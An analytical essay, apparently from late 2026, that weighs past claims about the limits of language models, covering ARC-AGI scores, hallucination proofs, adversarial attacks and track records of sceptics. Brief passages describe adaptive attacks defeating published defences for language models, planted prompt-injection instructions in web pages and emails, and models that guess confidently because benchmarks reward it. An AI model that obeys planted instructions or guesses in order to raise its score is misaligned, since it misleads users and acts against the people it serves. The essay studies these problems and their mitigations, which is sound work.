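Chollet called o3's result a genuine breakthrough and wrote that it fixed "the fundamental limitation of the LLM paradigm". He classed o3 as something other than a language model, so he did not conclude that he had been wrong about language models. He thought o3 searched through many possible chains of thought, probably with a second model judging them, and he counted each chain as a program written in ordinary language. He had long recommended program search guided by a neural network as the best route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), so on this reading o3 came close to his proposal. He noted that o3 still differed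 from it because nobody can run a program in ordinary language and check it directly, and because o3 relied on examples of reasoning that people had written and labelled.

This classification is weak because Chollet didn't know how o3 worked, and he admitted that "we can only speculate" about the details. He also wrote that o3 proved "architecture is everything", which does not follow from its score. DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by training DeepSeek-V3 further without changing the architecture, so a model can learn to reason at length through training alone. OpenAI had also trained the o3 preview on 75% of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. The preview's score also rose to 87.5% when it used about 172 times as much computing power, at a cost of $4,560 per puzzle, compared with about $5 for a person.

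Chollet's narrower claim holds up better. He said that nobody could have reached o3's score by making GPT-4 bigger and training it on more data. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (Chollet, 2025), the abstract of a conference talk, he claimed only that large-scale pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, had "plateaued on true generalization". A language model that improves through a later stage of training does not refute this. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports that GPT-4.5 and Llama 4, two large models without long reasoning, scored 0% on ARC-AGI-2. This is weak support, because o3 did hardly better.

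### One model in three set-ups

ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple video games. The player sees a grid of coloured squares and a list of allowed actions, and has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. A score of 100% means finishing every level with no more actions than the median person who completed it. Every frontier system scored below 1% at launch, as Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*.

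In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* attributed the score to AI's difficulty with fluid intelligence, the ability to handle something new, which the games require. OpenAI examined how the model had played and found another cause. In ARC Prize's software, the model lost its private reasoning after every move and had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record grew too long, the oldest moves disappeared as well. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that scores tripled when the model could keep its reasoning and summarise old material. That same month, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, went further with a scaffold called Schema. It has the model write the rules of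 each game as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan.

| Set-up for GPT-5.6 Sol | Score on the public games |
|---|---|
| ARC Prize's standard software | 13.3% |
| Keeps past reasoning and summarises old material | 38.3% |
| Schema | 95.4% |

The weights were the same in all three rows. The Schema result is somewhat inflated, because the team replayed low-scoring games at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result. Its developers could also study the public games in advance. The rise from 13% to 95% is still too large to ignore. In July 2026, whether GPT-5.6 could learn unfamiliar games depended on whether "GPT-5.6" meant the model in the standard software or the model with a scaffold.

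ARC Prize keeps its standard set-up because it treats every company's model alike, and because the foundation believes that a future AGI should be able to win under those conditions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* announced that ARC Prize would report results from both the standard set-up and an adapted one that uses each company's own memory features. The choice of set-up affects which model comes first. Faisal reports that Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 81.2% to 70.3% on the standard set-up, but that GPT-6.2 Astra leads by 100% to 97.7% on the adapted one.

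The adapted set-up seems fairer for a comparison with people, because human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago. Schema goes beyond what the human players had, since ARC Prize gave them no way to write and run programs.

### Marcus and hybrid systems

Gary Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks need to be combined with symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules, variables and programs. In his view, networks learn well but generalise badly and symbolic systems do the opposite, so he favours a "neurosymbolic" hybrid. He considers tools that let language models run code to be such hybrids. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he writes about Anthropic's programming agent: "Claude Code isn't better because of scaling. It's better because it is neurosymbolic."

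The usual reply is that AI companies overcame the limitations by extending language models. Anthropic didn't have to replace the neural network with one of Marcus's designs. The network learned to write programs, and ordinary software ran them. Better networks also mattered. *November Inflection* (2026) traces the leap in AI programming to November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, and credits that model together with Claude Code. Scaling alone may not explain the leap, but the ability to run code doesn't explain it either, because chatbots had already had that ability for years.

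ARC-AGI-3 allows a more direct check, because GPT-6 Astra could not run code in either of ARC Prize's main set-ups and still scored 62.7% in one and 99.9% in the other. It wrote itself notes in a compact shorthand that recorded where objects were and what moves to make, in order. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, found it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds symbolic models like these. But the shorthand is text that a neural network wrote and read back. If that makes a system neurosymbolic, so does any chain of thought with an equation in it, and it is hard to imagine a successful language model that would count as evidence against Marcus's view. If only running code counts, GPT-6 Astra got these scores without it.

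Schema is better evidence for Marcus, because it more than doubled the score GPT-5.6 reached with its memory intact. An experiment with a hybrid in the stricter sense, where the symbolic part does its own reasoning, is also better evidence. Case and Danger (2026), in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, built a program without any neural network that solved 13.3% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent each. The program reached 31.5% when combined with the neural system that won the 2025 contest with about 24%. This suggests that the two approaches complement each other, although extended language models were scoring above 90% on ARC-AGI-2 by July.

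A system's success often can't be credited to one component. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent built on an open language model that writes and tests programs. The agent scored 87.2% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.6% on ARC-AGI-3 on the contest's public leaderboards. Frieder attributes these scores to many choices in design and training rather than to any single component.

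### A true claim about a part can be a bad forecast

Claims about language models should be judged separately as descriptions of a component, such as a model that answers without reasoning or tools, and as forecasts of what people will build with that component. For example, a car engine cannot steer, but that would have been a poor reason to predict that nobody would build cars.

Chollet did fairly well on the first question and badly on the second. In a 2024 interview he complained that OpenAI's success had made the field concentrate on language models, which he thought had delayed AGI. Within months OpenAI had o3, which by his own account supplied the missing ability. There had been some warning. Chollet himself pointed out that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had hinted in June 2023 that his company was researching this kind of search. A forecaster who accepted everything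 Chollet said about GPT-4 should still have asked who was working on the missing part and how hard it would be to add.

Marcus's record is similar. He can fairly say that he called for symbolic tools long before companies adopted them. But in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, a 2025 article about Apple's puzzle study, he wrote that models could make up for their weaknesses by writing Python code, but that "even this is not reliable". Less than a year later, he called a language model that writes and runs code the biggest advance since the language model itself. The two statements are consistent, since an unreliable tool can improve. Still, anyone who relied on the 2025 article would have greatly underestimated how useful programming agents would be in 2026.

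The component claim matters to researchers choosing what to work on, because it identifies what is missing. People who have to live with the finished systems need the forecast.

### When passing the test would change nothing

Kaj Sotala, who worked with Armstrong on the 2014 study of AI predictions, tried to avoid being misread in this way. *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* (Sotala, 2025) lists simple tasks that models of the time got wrong. In one, a model had to slide six labelled pieces around a three-by-three board. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made pieces vanish and reappear, and GPT-4.5 presented its 30-move solution as the shortest, although 15 moves were enough. OpenAI's o1 kept losing at noughts and crosses to the same strategy. In a story Claude wrote, a character left a jacket in a closet and later touched an item that was still in the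 jacket's pocket.

Sotala was certain that language models would manage these tasks easily after some training on them. But he argued that a model which needs special training for such simple tasks probably can't handle real novelty, so AGI would require a breakthrough. He therefore said in advance that if later models passed every test on his list, that would be "zero evidence" of their ability to reach AGI.

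A good reason for this, which also came up in the bet about pictures, is that a company can train its models on published tasks without making them better at anything else. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a breakthrough is needed, and expects a model to fail a new test 90% of the time if one is needed and 30% of the time if not. A failure raises that estimate to 75%, and a success lowers it to about 13%. But if companies have trained their models on the published test, a success is almost certain whether or not a breakthrough is needed, so it should hardly change anyone's mind.

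This position makes the claim hard to test, because failures on the list supported it but later successes on the same list cannot count against it. Anyone who takes the position has to name other results that would count against the claim, ideally before seeing them. Success on new puzzles of the same kinds, written after a model's training had finished, would be an obvious choice. ARC Prize keeps some of its puzzles private so that companies cannot train on those exact puzzles, although they can still practise the format.

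Sotala's sliding puzzle also shows how much a model's performance depends on the set-up. When he first asked Claude how one would solve such puzzles in general and only then gave it the board, it wrote and ran a program that found the 15-move solution. He took this as another sign of weakness, since the model had a good method available but did not use it unprompted. That is a reasonable criticism of the model as people ordinarily use it, but much weaker evidence that language models need a breakthrough, because a scaffold could automatically prompt the model with the general question first.

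### Moving goalposts on both sides

When AI beats a test, critics often respond with a harder one. ARC Prize has done so twice, and according to Faisal it plans ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027. This is less suspicious given that Chollet had said in 2024 that passing ARC-AGI would not amount to AGI. He also said that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. ARC-AGI-4, however, will be about inventing new ideas. If most people find that hard too, a low score won't be evidence for or against AGI by Chollet's standard.

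ARC Prize also acknowledged that one of its predictions was wrong. It had expected models to need many more actions than people to learn a game, even when the models eventually succeeded. In the adapted set-up, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

Defenders of language models have also redefined their terms. "Scaling" used to mean training bigger models on more text. Marcus recalls that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, partly backed away from that idea in late 2024 and suggested there might be new scaling laws for the computing power used while answering. A prediction that scaling will succeed is much safer if the word covers both. "Language model" has broadened too, and now often includes reinforcement learning, stored reasoning and tools.

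The same happens with test conditions and with AGI itself. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) points out that OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, but the company's announcement of GPT-6 Astra highlighted the 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and gave no result on GDPval, its test of professional tasks. People then compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6's 7.8%, but The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that the two scores come from different set-ups. On the standard set-up, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months, which is still impressive.

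## Limits that were expected to yield and have not

Overcoming one limit is weak evidence about another with a different cause, though anyone who watched language models learn to plan and then master the ARC-AGI puzzles might expect their other weaknesses to disappear too. Lenat's forecasts for Cyc were an early example of calling a limit fixable when no fix was near. A more recent example involves hallucination, in which a language model confidently states something false.

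### Deadlines for hallucination

In June 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the start-up Inflection AI, wrote that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025". The same month Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an audience in India that within a year and a half or two years the problem would be much improved and people would no longer be talking about it.

In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025).

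Newer models answer more factual questions correctly, but they still often give wrong answers instead of declining. According to the website Live in the Future, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly on AA-Omniscience, a hard test of factual knowledge, in April 2026. That was the best score so far, but the model also had a "hallucination rate" of 86%, meaning that it gave a wrong answer to 86% of the questions it didn't get right and declined to answer the rest. Out of 100 questions, it therefore got 57 right and about 37 wrong, and declined to answer about six.

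Some researchers believe that hallucination is provably unavoidable and that nobody could therefore have kept the promises of 2023. The two best-known proofs rely on very different assumptions.

### A proof that every model is wrong somewhere

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) treats a language model as a program that gives one answer to each question, and the truth as a function that gives the correct answer to each. In this framework, a model hallucinates if even one of its answers differs from the correct one.

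Their proof lists all the models in some class and all possible questions, and then constructs a truth that contradicts the first model on the first question, the second model on the second question, and so on. With three models and yes-or-no questions, it might look like this:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 2 | yes | **yes** | no |
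| Model 3 | no | yes | **no** |
| Constructed truth | no | no | yes |

Every model on the list is wrong at least once. The list can be infinite and include every stage of every model's training, so more data doesn't help. If any text can be an answer, there are infinitely many possible answers, so the correct answer at each step can also differ from those of all the models listed so far. Model 1 is then wrong on every question, Model 2 on every question from the second onwards, and each later model on infinitely many.

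The proof is correct, but it assumes that the truth could be any function a computer can calculate, including one designed to contradict the models. Real facts, such as the capital of France, do not depend on what a model answers. The proof rules out a training method that would work in every conceivable world. Xu and colleagues conclude that hallucination is also unavoidable in the real world because their formal world is part of it, but a model that would fail in some possible world need not fail in ours.

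Xu and colleagues have a better argument about hard problems that do exist. A model whose running time grows only as a fixed power of the input length cannot list all strings of n letters from a two-letter alphabet, because there are 2^n of them, which is more than a quadrillion when n is 50. But the same limit applies to any other program with that much time, and few users need the list. They also say that their general theorem does not apply to a model that gets information from a database or search engine, as many chatbots now do.

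A model can make infinitely many errors and still err rarely in practice. If it answered every question of up to a million words correctly and every longer one wrongly, hardly any user would ever see an error. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, prove that enough good training data can make the probability of hallucination as small as one likes, and that this is compatible with the theorem of Xu and colleagues. But their result assumes nothing about patterns in language, so "enough" data could mean examples of nearly every question people are likely to ask.

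### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) avoids both problems by estimating a rate of hallucination for facts that people do ask about. Its proof concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts, such as birthdays or what somebody had for lunch last Tuesday.

The proof uses an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of the birthday statements in a large sample of text appear there only once, then about 20% of the birthday statements in further text will be ones the sample did not contain. A model that predicts text well has to be calibrated, meaning its probabilities match how often things happen, just as it should rain on about 30% of the days for which a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain. The model must therefore give about 20% of its probability for birthday statements to ones it has never seen.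 It can't tell which of these are true, and each person has 364 wrong dates for every right one, so nearly 20% of the birthday statements it generates will be false, even if its training text contained no errors.

The result depends on several assumptions, including that no unseen fact is much more probable than the others. *Innovation* (2026) points out that without this assumption, the bound is uninformative once the training text is large enough. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested the relationship experimentally and found that its exact size varied a good deal between models and datasets, so the formula predicts a particular model's error rate poorly.

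The proof also doesn't explain many familiar hallucinations. Arithmetic follows rules, and real article titles usually appear in many places, so the proof gives no reason for a model to make arithmetic errors or invent titles. And it applies only to calibrated models. Developers first train a model to predict text, which tends to make it calibrated, and then train it further to give useful answers, which can reduce both hallucination and calibration. Despite their paper's title, Kalai and Vempala warn readers not to conclude that hallucination is inevitable.

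### Why guessing pays

Even if later training can reduce hallucination, much of it remains. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests developers use to compare models. Most give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

Suppose a model can reliably answer 60 out of 100 questions and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It scores 60 if it responds "I don't know" to the other 40. Guessing raises its expected score to 68 but also produces an average of 32 false answers, so a developer who selects for the higher score will end up with the model that guesses.

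A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a correct answer scores 1 point, a wrong one loses L points and "I don't know" scores 0, a model with probability p of being right will average p − (1 − p)L points by answering.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Wrong answer costs 1 | Wrong answer costs 3 | Wrong answer costs 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2 | −0.6 | −2.2 | −7.0 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
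| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, a guess with even a 20% chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". If a right answer earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero, a penalty of t/(1 − t) points makes guessing worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above t. A threshold of 75%, for example, requires a penalty of 3 points. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question, so that the model can take it into account. They looked at ten popular tests and found that nine marked answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for admitting ignorance.

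This kind of marking can reverse a ranking. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The model o4-mini answered slightly more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini, but it attempted almost every question and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

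They also gave SimpleQA's 4,326 questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and told the models how they would be scored. The models declined more often when the penalty for errors was larger, but not often enough. With penalties equivalent to 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. These scores mean that more than a quarter of the answers each model gave were wrong at a penalty of 3, and more than a tenth at a penalty of 9.

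One simple remedy was to have the model answer each question twice and give an answer only if the two agreed. This reduced errors but also correct answers, so a developer seeking the highest score under ordinary marking would have rejected it. When the question stated the penalty for wrong answers, the remedy improved the scores of all four models.

This supports the view that current tests discourage a useful fix, but the researchers didn't retrain any model under the new marking, so the experiment doesn't show how much hallucination would remain. Telling models about the penalty was not enough. Live in the Future says the paper shows that hallucination is "structurally inevitable", which is nearly the opposite of its conclusion. Kalai and colleagues attribute hallucination to training objectives and incentives "rather than an inherent LLM deficiency".

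### Does "I don't know" escape the proofs?

A model that always replies "I don't know" never hallucinates. Neither does a program described by Kalai and colleagues, which answers only what it can with a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and declines everything else. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* concludes that hallucinations are not inevitable in real models either, because a model can abstain. It also says that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no answer that anyone could find.

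Xu and colleagues accept that a model that answers nothing makes no errors. But they point out that once a model answers any question outside its training data, that answer is wrong in some possible world. The same is true of a person who answers a question.

*Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) shows that, in some parts of mathematics, a model may have to leave many questions unanswered to avoid all errors. Given a standard set of axioms for arithmetic with addition and multiplication, no program that always replies can answer "yes" to every statement that follows from the axioms and "no" to every statement that contradicts them. This holds even if any reply is allowed for the remaining statements. A program that always replies and never makes a mistake must therefore decline to answer for some statements that the axioms prove or disprove. It could search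 for a proof, but there is no general way to determine when to give up.

For arithmetic with addition alone, a program can decide whether any statement is true, so the limit depends on the subject. Imamura also stresses that the theorem is about the worst case and doesn't estimate how often real models hallucinate.

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) discusses a related theorem by Bastounis and colleagues, under which a system that reasons consistently and always answers will make infinitely many errors on some classes of problem, including one in basic arithmetic. To avoid this, the system must be able to leave problems unanswered. The paper does not apply the theorem directly to language models, because nobody has shown that they reason consistently in the required sense.

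No system can correctly answer every question people might ask, and that limit is inherent. But none of these proofs about hallucination rules out a model that rarely states falsehoods and says so when it doesn't know. The promises of 2023 were about such a model, and they were wrong about the timing.

### How far the general case reaches

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* is the most ambitious attempt to show that such weaknesses are permanent. It offers theorems as well as examples, and it covers hallucination, degraded reasoning, poor use of long texts, unreliable retrieval of documents and mistakes in combining text with images.

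Its case on hallucination starts with Xu and colleagues' argument from constructed truths, so it has the same gap between possible worlds and ours. (Its proof that each model fails infinitely often also contains a slip that Xu and colleagues' version does not. It chooses which model to contradict on question k by taking the remainder of k divided by k + 1, which is always k, so it contradicts each model only once.) The next theorem uses the halting problem but allows only yes or no as answers, which excludes "I don't know".

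Another argument is that a model of finite size cannot memorise unlimited arbitrary facts. This is true, as it is of a library, but a model can look facts up or admit that it doesn't have them. The paper counters that looking things up reduces hallucination without eliminating it in every case. That is a reasonable argument against expecting perfection, but it doesn't show that the error rate can't become very low.

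Some of the other limits look fixable on the paper's own account. Models often make poor use of long texts. Llama 3.1, for example, accepts 128,000 tokens but uses only about 64,000 effectively. One cause the paper gives is that training text contains few connections between distant words. In 2,048-token stretches of one large dataset, fewer than 5% of the training pairs were near the maximum distance apart. The paper suggests changing the training to compensate for this shortage of data.

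It also argues that a relevant word gets lost among the others as the text grows, because its attention score must exceed theirs by a margin that grows with ln N, where N is the number of tokens. But ln N is about 6.9 for a thousand tokens and 13.8 for a million, so the required margin only doubles when the text becomes a thousand times longer.

The argument that creativity must reduce accuracy is weaker still, because it is circular. Its premise is that accuracy plus a multiple of creativity equals a constant, which already means that one must fall when the other rises. Choosing less probable words does tend to produce both more variety and more errors, but a model can vary its choice of words for a poem and stay cautious about a date.

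Coveney and Succi (2025) argue in *The wall confronting large language models* that scaling cannot make language models reliable enough for science with any reasonable amount of resources. Prediction error falls roughly in proportion to N^(−0.1), where N is the size of the model or the amount of data. Halving the error therefore requires a model or dataset about 1,000 times as large, and reducing it tenfold requires one about ten billion times as large.

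This is a serious objection to relying on size alone. But the error in the formula measures how well a model predicts the next word, which Coveney and Succi admit is not the same as how often its answers are wrong. They also leave out reasoning models, which can correct their own mistakes. Their argument therefore applies to making models larger, which developers were already supplementing with other methods.

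### Small changes that fool a network

Hallucination has persisted even though nobody is trying to cause it, and adversarial inputs are harder to deal with because attackers deliberately look for them. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues drew attention to image changes that people can't see but that can make a network mistake a cat for a dog. Researchers have proposed defences ever since, but many that looked successful failed once someone designed an attack specifically for them.

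In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences from a leading conference. Seven worked mainly by hiding the information the usual attacks relied on, without removing the weakness. The team broke six of those completely and one partly. Two years later, Florian Tramèr and colleagues defeated all 13 of the newer defences they studied. In October 2025 a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind tested 12 defences for language models. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but attacks adapted to the defences succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

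The defenders had usually tested against existing attacks. A low failure rate on those gives little information about what an attacker will try after learning how the defence works.

Training a network on altered images as well as ordinary ones has lasted as a defence. On a standard test with small pictures, the best networks classified under half of the images correctly under strong attack in 2018 and about three-quarters by 2024. Some methods can also prove that no change below a given size will alter a network's answer, but only when that size is quite small. Nobody has proved that every neural network must have this weakness, but more than a decade of work has not removed it.

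Planted instructions, or prompt injection, are a related problem for language models that read web pages and emails. In December 2025 OpenAI compared them to scams and social engineering and wrote that they were unlikely ever to be fully "solved". The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned the same month that they might never be completely preventable. These are expert forecasts, not proofs. Both organisations recommend limiting the damage as well as blocking attacks, for instance by giving a model fewer permissions or asking a person to approve important actions.

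### Driverless cars: late, but not impossible

In 2013 Nissan promised to sell self-driving cars by 2020. In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Neither happened. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, did open a driverless service to the public in 2020, but only in part of the Phoenix area.

By February 2026 Waymo was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas, so it would have been wrong to conclude from the missed deadlines that computers could never drive in city traffic. But the service was still limited to chosen areas, and remote staff could advise the driving software in unclear situations. Driving anywhere a person can is harder, and Waymo's success in some cities does not show that anyone has achieved it.

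One reason for the delay is that safety on ordinary trips proves very little. Americans have roughly one road death per 90 million miles driven. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years. A larger fleet would need less time, so the problem is slow to solve but not inherent.

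### What the lasting limits have in common

One sign that a limit may last is an adversary who can search for the machine's worst case and profit from a single failure. Having an opponent is not enough, since computers beat people at chess and go long ago. But even go programs turned out to be vulnerable to this kind of search. In 2023 the amateur Kellin Pelrine beat a superhuman program in 14 of 15 games with a strange strategy that another computer had discovered. The program was still far better than Pelrine at ordinary go.

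Some limits have also persisted because the task demands near-perfect reliability. Each step from 90% to 99% to 99.9% requires removing nine-tenths of the remaining failures, which tend to be rarer and stranger. Driving is less forgiving than mathematics with computer-checked proofs, because a mistake at a junction can cause a crash, while a failed proof does no harm and can be tried again.

Limits also tend to last when the system's objective rewards the failure, or when avoiding the failure would make the system worse at its task. Predicting text well conflicts with never inventing a birthday, and a test that doesn't penalize wrong answers rewards guessing. An agent that ignored everything in an email would be safe from instructions planted there, but it couldn't do what its user wanted with the email. More capability doesn't automatically remove such a conflict, so someone has to change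 the objective or accept worse results on one of the two goals.

These signs help predict how long a limit will last, but they don't show that it is inherent. They were mostly absent from the planning and puzzle tests that models mastered quickly. In those tests, nobody was choosing new tasks to defeat a particular model, and a few failures did no harm. Where the signs are present, the remedies so far have often narrowed the task: models decline questions, agents have fewer permissions, and cars stay within a mapped area. That can make a system useful years before anyone solves the original problem.

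## Track records of limitation claims and why the errors persist

Models passed planning tests within months, and hallucination has persisted past the dates predicted for its end, but a few well-known cases can't show how often claims about AI limits turn out to be wrong. Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, writes that researchers who study language models have a "poor track record" of saying what such models could never do. Carlini, one of the three security researchers who broke most of the 2018 defences against altered images, knows the field well, but he doesn't count how many of these claims failed.

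### Why a list of failures gives no failure rate

A list of sceptics who were wrong contains only failures, so it would look much the same whether 5% or 95% of sceptical claims had failed. A refutation has a date and a named model, but a claim that something will never happen isn't confirmed on any particular day, so it makes no news while it holds.

Lists of failed optimists have a similar defect. They tend to leave out people who gave no deadline, because those predictions can't be shown to be late. Musk gave a deadline for his million robotaxis, so anyone could see in 2021 that he had missed it.

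A fair count would start from claims collected when people made them, including those not yet refuted. AI Impacts, a research group, has done something similar for mathematical conjectures. It took conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, recorded when people proposed and settled them, and applied the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method from medical statistics.

The same method would work for limitation claims, with each claim that still stands counted for as long as it has been observed. Suppose someone collects ten claims and two fail in the first year, so 80% survive it. Three of the other eight are only a year old, so they are left out of the second year's count. If one of the remaining five fails in the second year, 80% survive that year too, and the estimated two-year survival rate is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%.

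AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* found a half-life of about 100 years, but warns that its list is probably biased. A conjecture gets onto Wikipedia only if people remember it as notable, and they may well forget those proved within a month. A list of famous claims about AI would have the same problem.

### Four limits written down in advance

Carlini admits that he was wrong himself. Looking back at his talks from about 2018 to 2021, he found that he had treated language models as fun toys with no practical use, even after GPT-3. Around 2021 he was fairly certain that training on next-token prediction could not produce text that stayed coherent for more than a few paragraphs.

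In March 2025 he asked anyone who believed in a fundamental limit to commit to a specific one, and offered four candidates. He thought three of them were already partly wrong.

| Candidate limit | What a language model could never do | Evidence against it in March 2025, according to Carlini |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from little data | Learn a board game from its rules, or a programming language from its manual | o3 solved ARC-AGI puzzles from fewer than four examples, at great expense |
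| Exceeding the training data | Train on low-quality text and produce something clearly better than the best of it | Models trained on games by weak chess players played better than in any of those games |
| Reasoning beyond a fixed depth | Solve problems that need more than a fixed number of steps | Chain of thought |
| Producing new knowledge | Do anything people don't already know how to do | None, but he found the claim hard to define |

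By late 2026 the first claim was false for learning from a prompt. In ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games without seeing the rules, usually in fewer actions than people needed. That is close to Carlini's board game, though it doesn't test the programming language. But Carlini accepted that training a model takes many orders of magnitude more data than a person needs, and learning a game quickly after that training doesn't change this.

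The chess result had already refuted the second claim as he worded it. A model can play better than the weak players it learned from if their mistakes vary. Suppose they find the best move 40% of the time and otherwise make one of six different mistakes, each 10% of the time. A model that always chooses the most common move will then always play the best one. The proofs of 2026 refute the broader idea that a model can't go beyond its training text, since no text contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. They don't test whether a model can surpass low-quality text, because the models were also trained on a great deal of excellent mathematics.

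Carlini's third claim is true of a single pass through the network, but not of a model that writes out its reasoning. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates very roughly that each result in OpenAI's mathematics release of October 6, 2026 took between 1 and 20 million tokens. Some of that work may have run in parallel, but the number of passes is still far larger than the number of layers in any model.

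The same release is the best evidence on whether AI can produce new knowledge. It contained 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech and colleagues report that the papers fully solved 63% of the problems and solved special cases of another 27%. One paper proved that no algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether the equation has a solution in fractions. This question, Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, had stayed open even though the version for whole-number solutions was settled in 1970. A solution to the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, followed in November. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, points out that only one of the seven had a solution at the start of the year.

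So the fourth claim is also false on any ordinary meaning of "new knowledge". Someone could still object that the models only recombined old ideas. According to Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised one of his own tricks in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart", but he still called the solutions deeply creative. Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) of "clever new ideas" in all 372 papers.

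Carlini anticipated this problem when he noted that "new" usually means applying old ideas to different problems, and he described some of his own research that way. A definition of "new" that excludes recombining old ideas would also exclude much of what people discover.

Joint work by humans and AI is even harder to score. Epoch AI's *Open problems* counts a problem as solved by AI only if the core ideas were unambiguously the AI's. It left out one solution because an author said it would be practically impossible to draw a sharp line between the human and AI reasoning.

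All four claims have therefore failed on at least one natural reading, three of them before Carlini published the list. This doesn't show how often limitation claims fail in general, because he picked claims he already doubted. The list is still useful because its wording predates the 2026 evidence, so nobody could have adjusted it to fit.

### Who has to prove what

Carlini's essay puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that a machine will do everything a person can, only better. That person has to give reasons, and "you can't prove it's impossible" isn't one. But he thinks that once a trend has held while computing power grew a millionfold, someone who expects it to stop may have to explain why.

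He compared AI progress to trying to reach the moon. Towers and hot-air balloons get closer to it, but physics explains why neither will ever arrive. He knew of no such law for language models, but he noted that a trend can end without one. NASA's share of the American federal budget grew about fortyfold in seven years, then fell, and nobody has walked on the moon since 1972. In early 2025 he saw a possible warning that AI progress could stall in a similar way, because GPT-4.5 was only slightly better than GPT-4 on most tests.

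Carlini still believed that something fundamental would eventually stop the rapid growth, but admitted he had "no earthly idea" what it would be. So he thought models could beat experts at most intellectual work within three to five years, but also that progress could plateau after a year or two. Progress over the first year and nine months has fit the first possibility much better.

"AI will match people at everything" and "AI can never do this" are separate claims, and failing to prove one doesn't establish the other. Carlini disclosed that he was about to join Anthropic, but he still put the case for a plateau very fairly.

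### Is AI mainly good at counterexamples?

Some claims about limits can be tested by counting. One such claim, made in the summer of 2026, was that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, single objects that break a general rule, and much less good at proving that a rule holds. The mathematician Timothy Gowers took the claim seriously in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (Gowers, 2026). He wrote in August that models could also prove difficult statements, but that they had solved nearly all of their most famous problems by finding counterexamples, and he named four of these problems.

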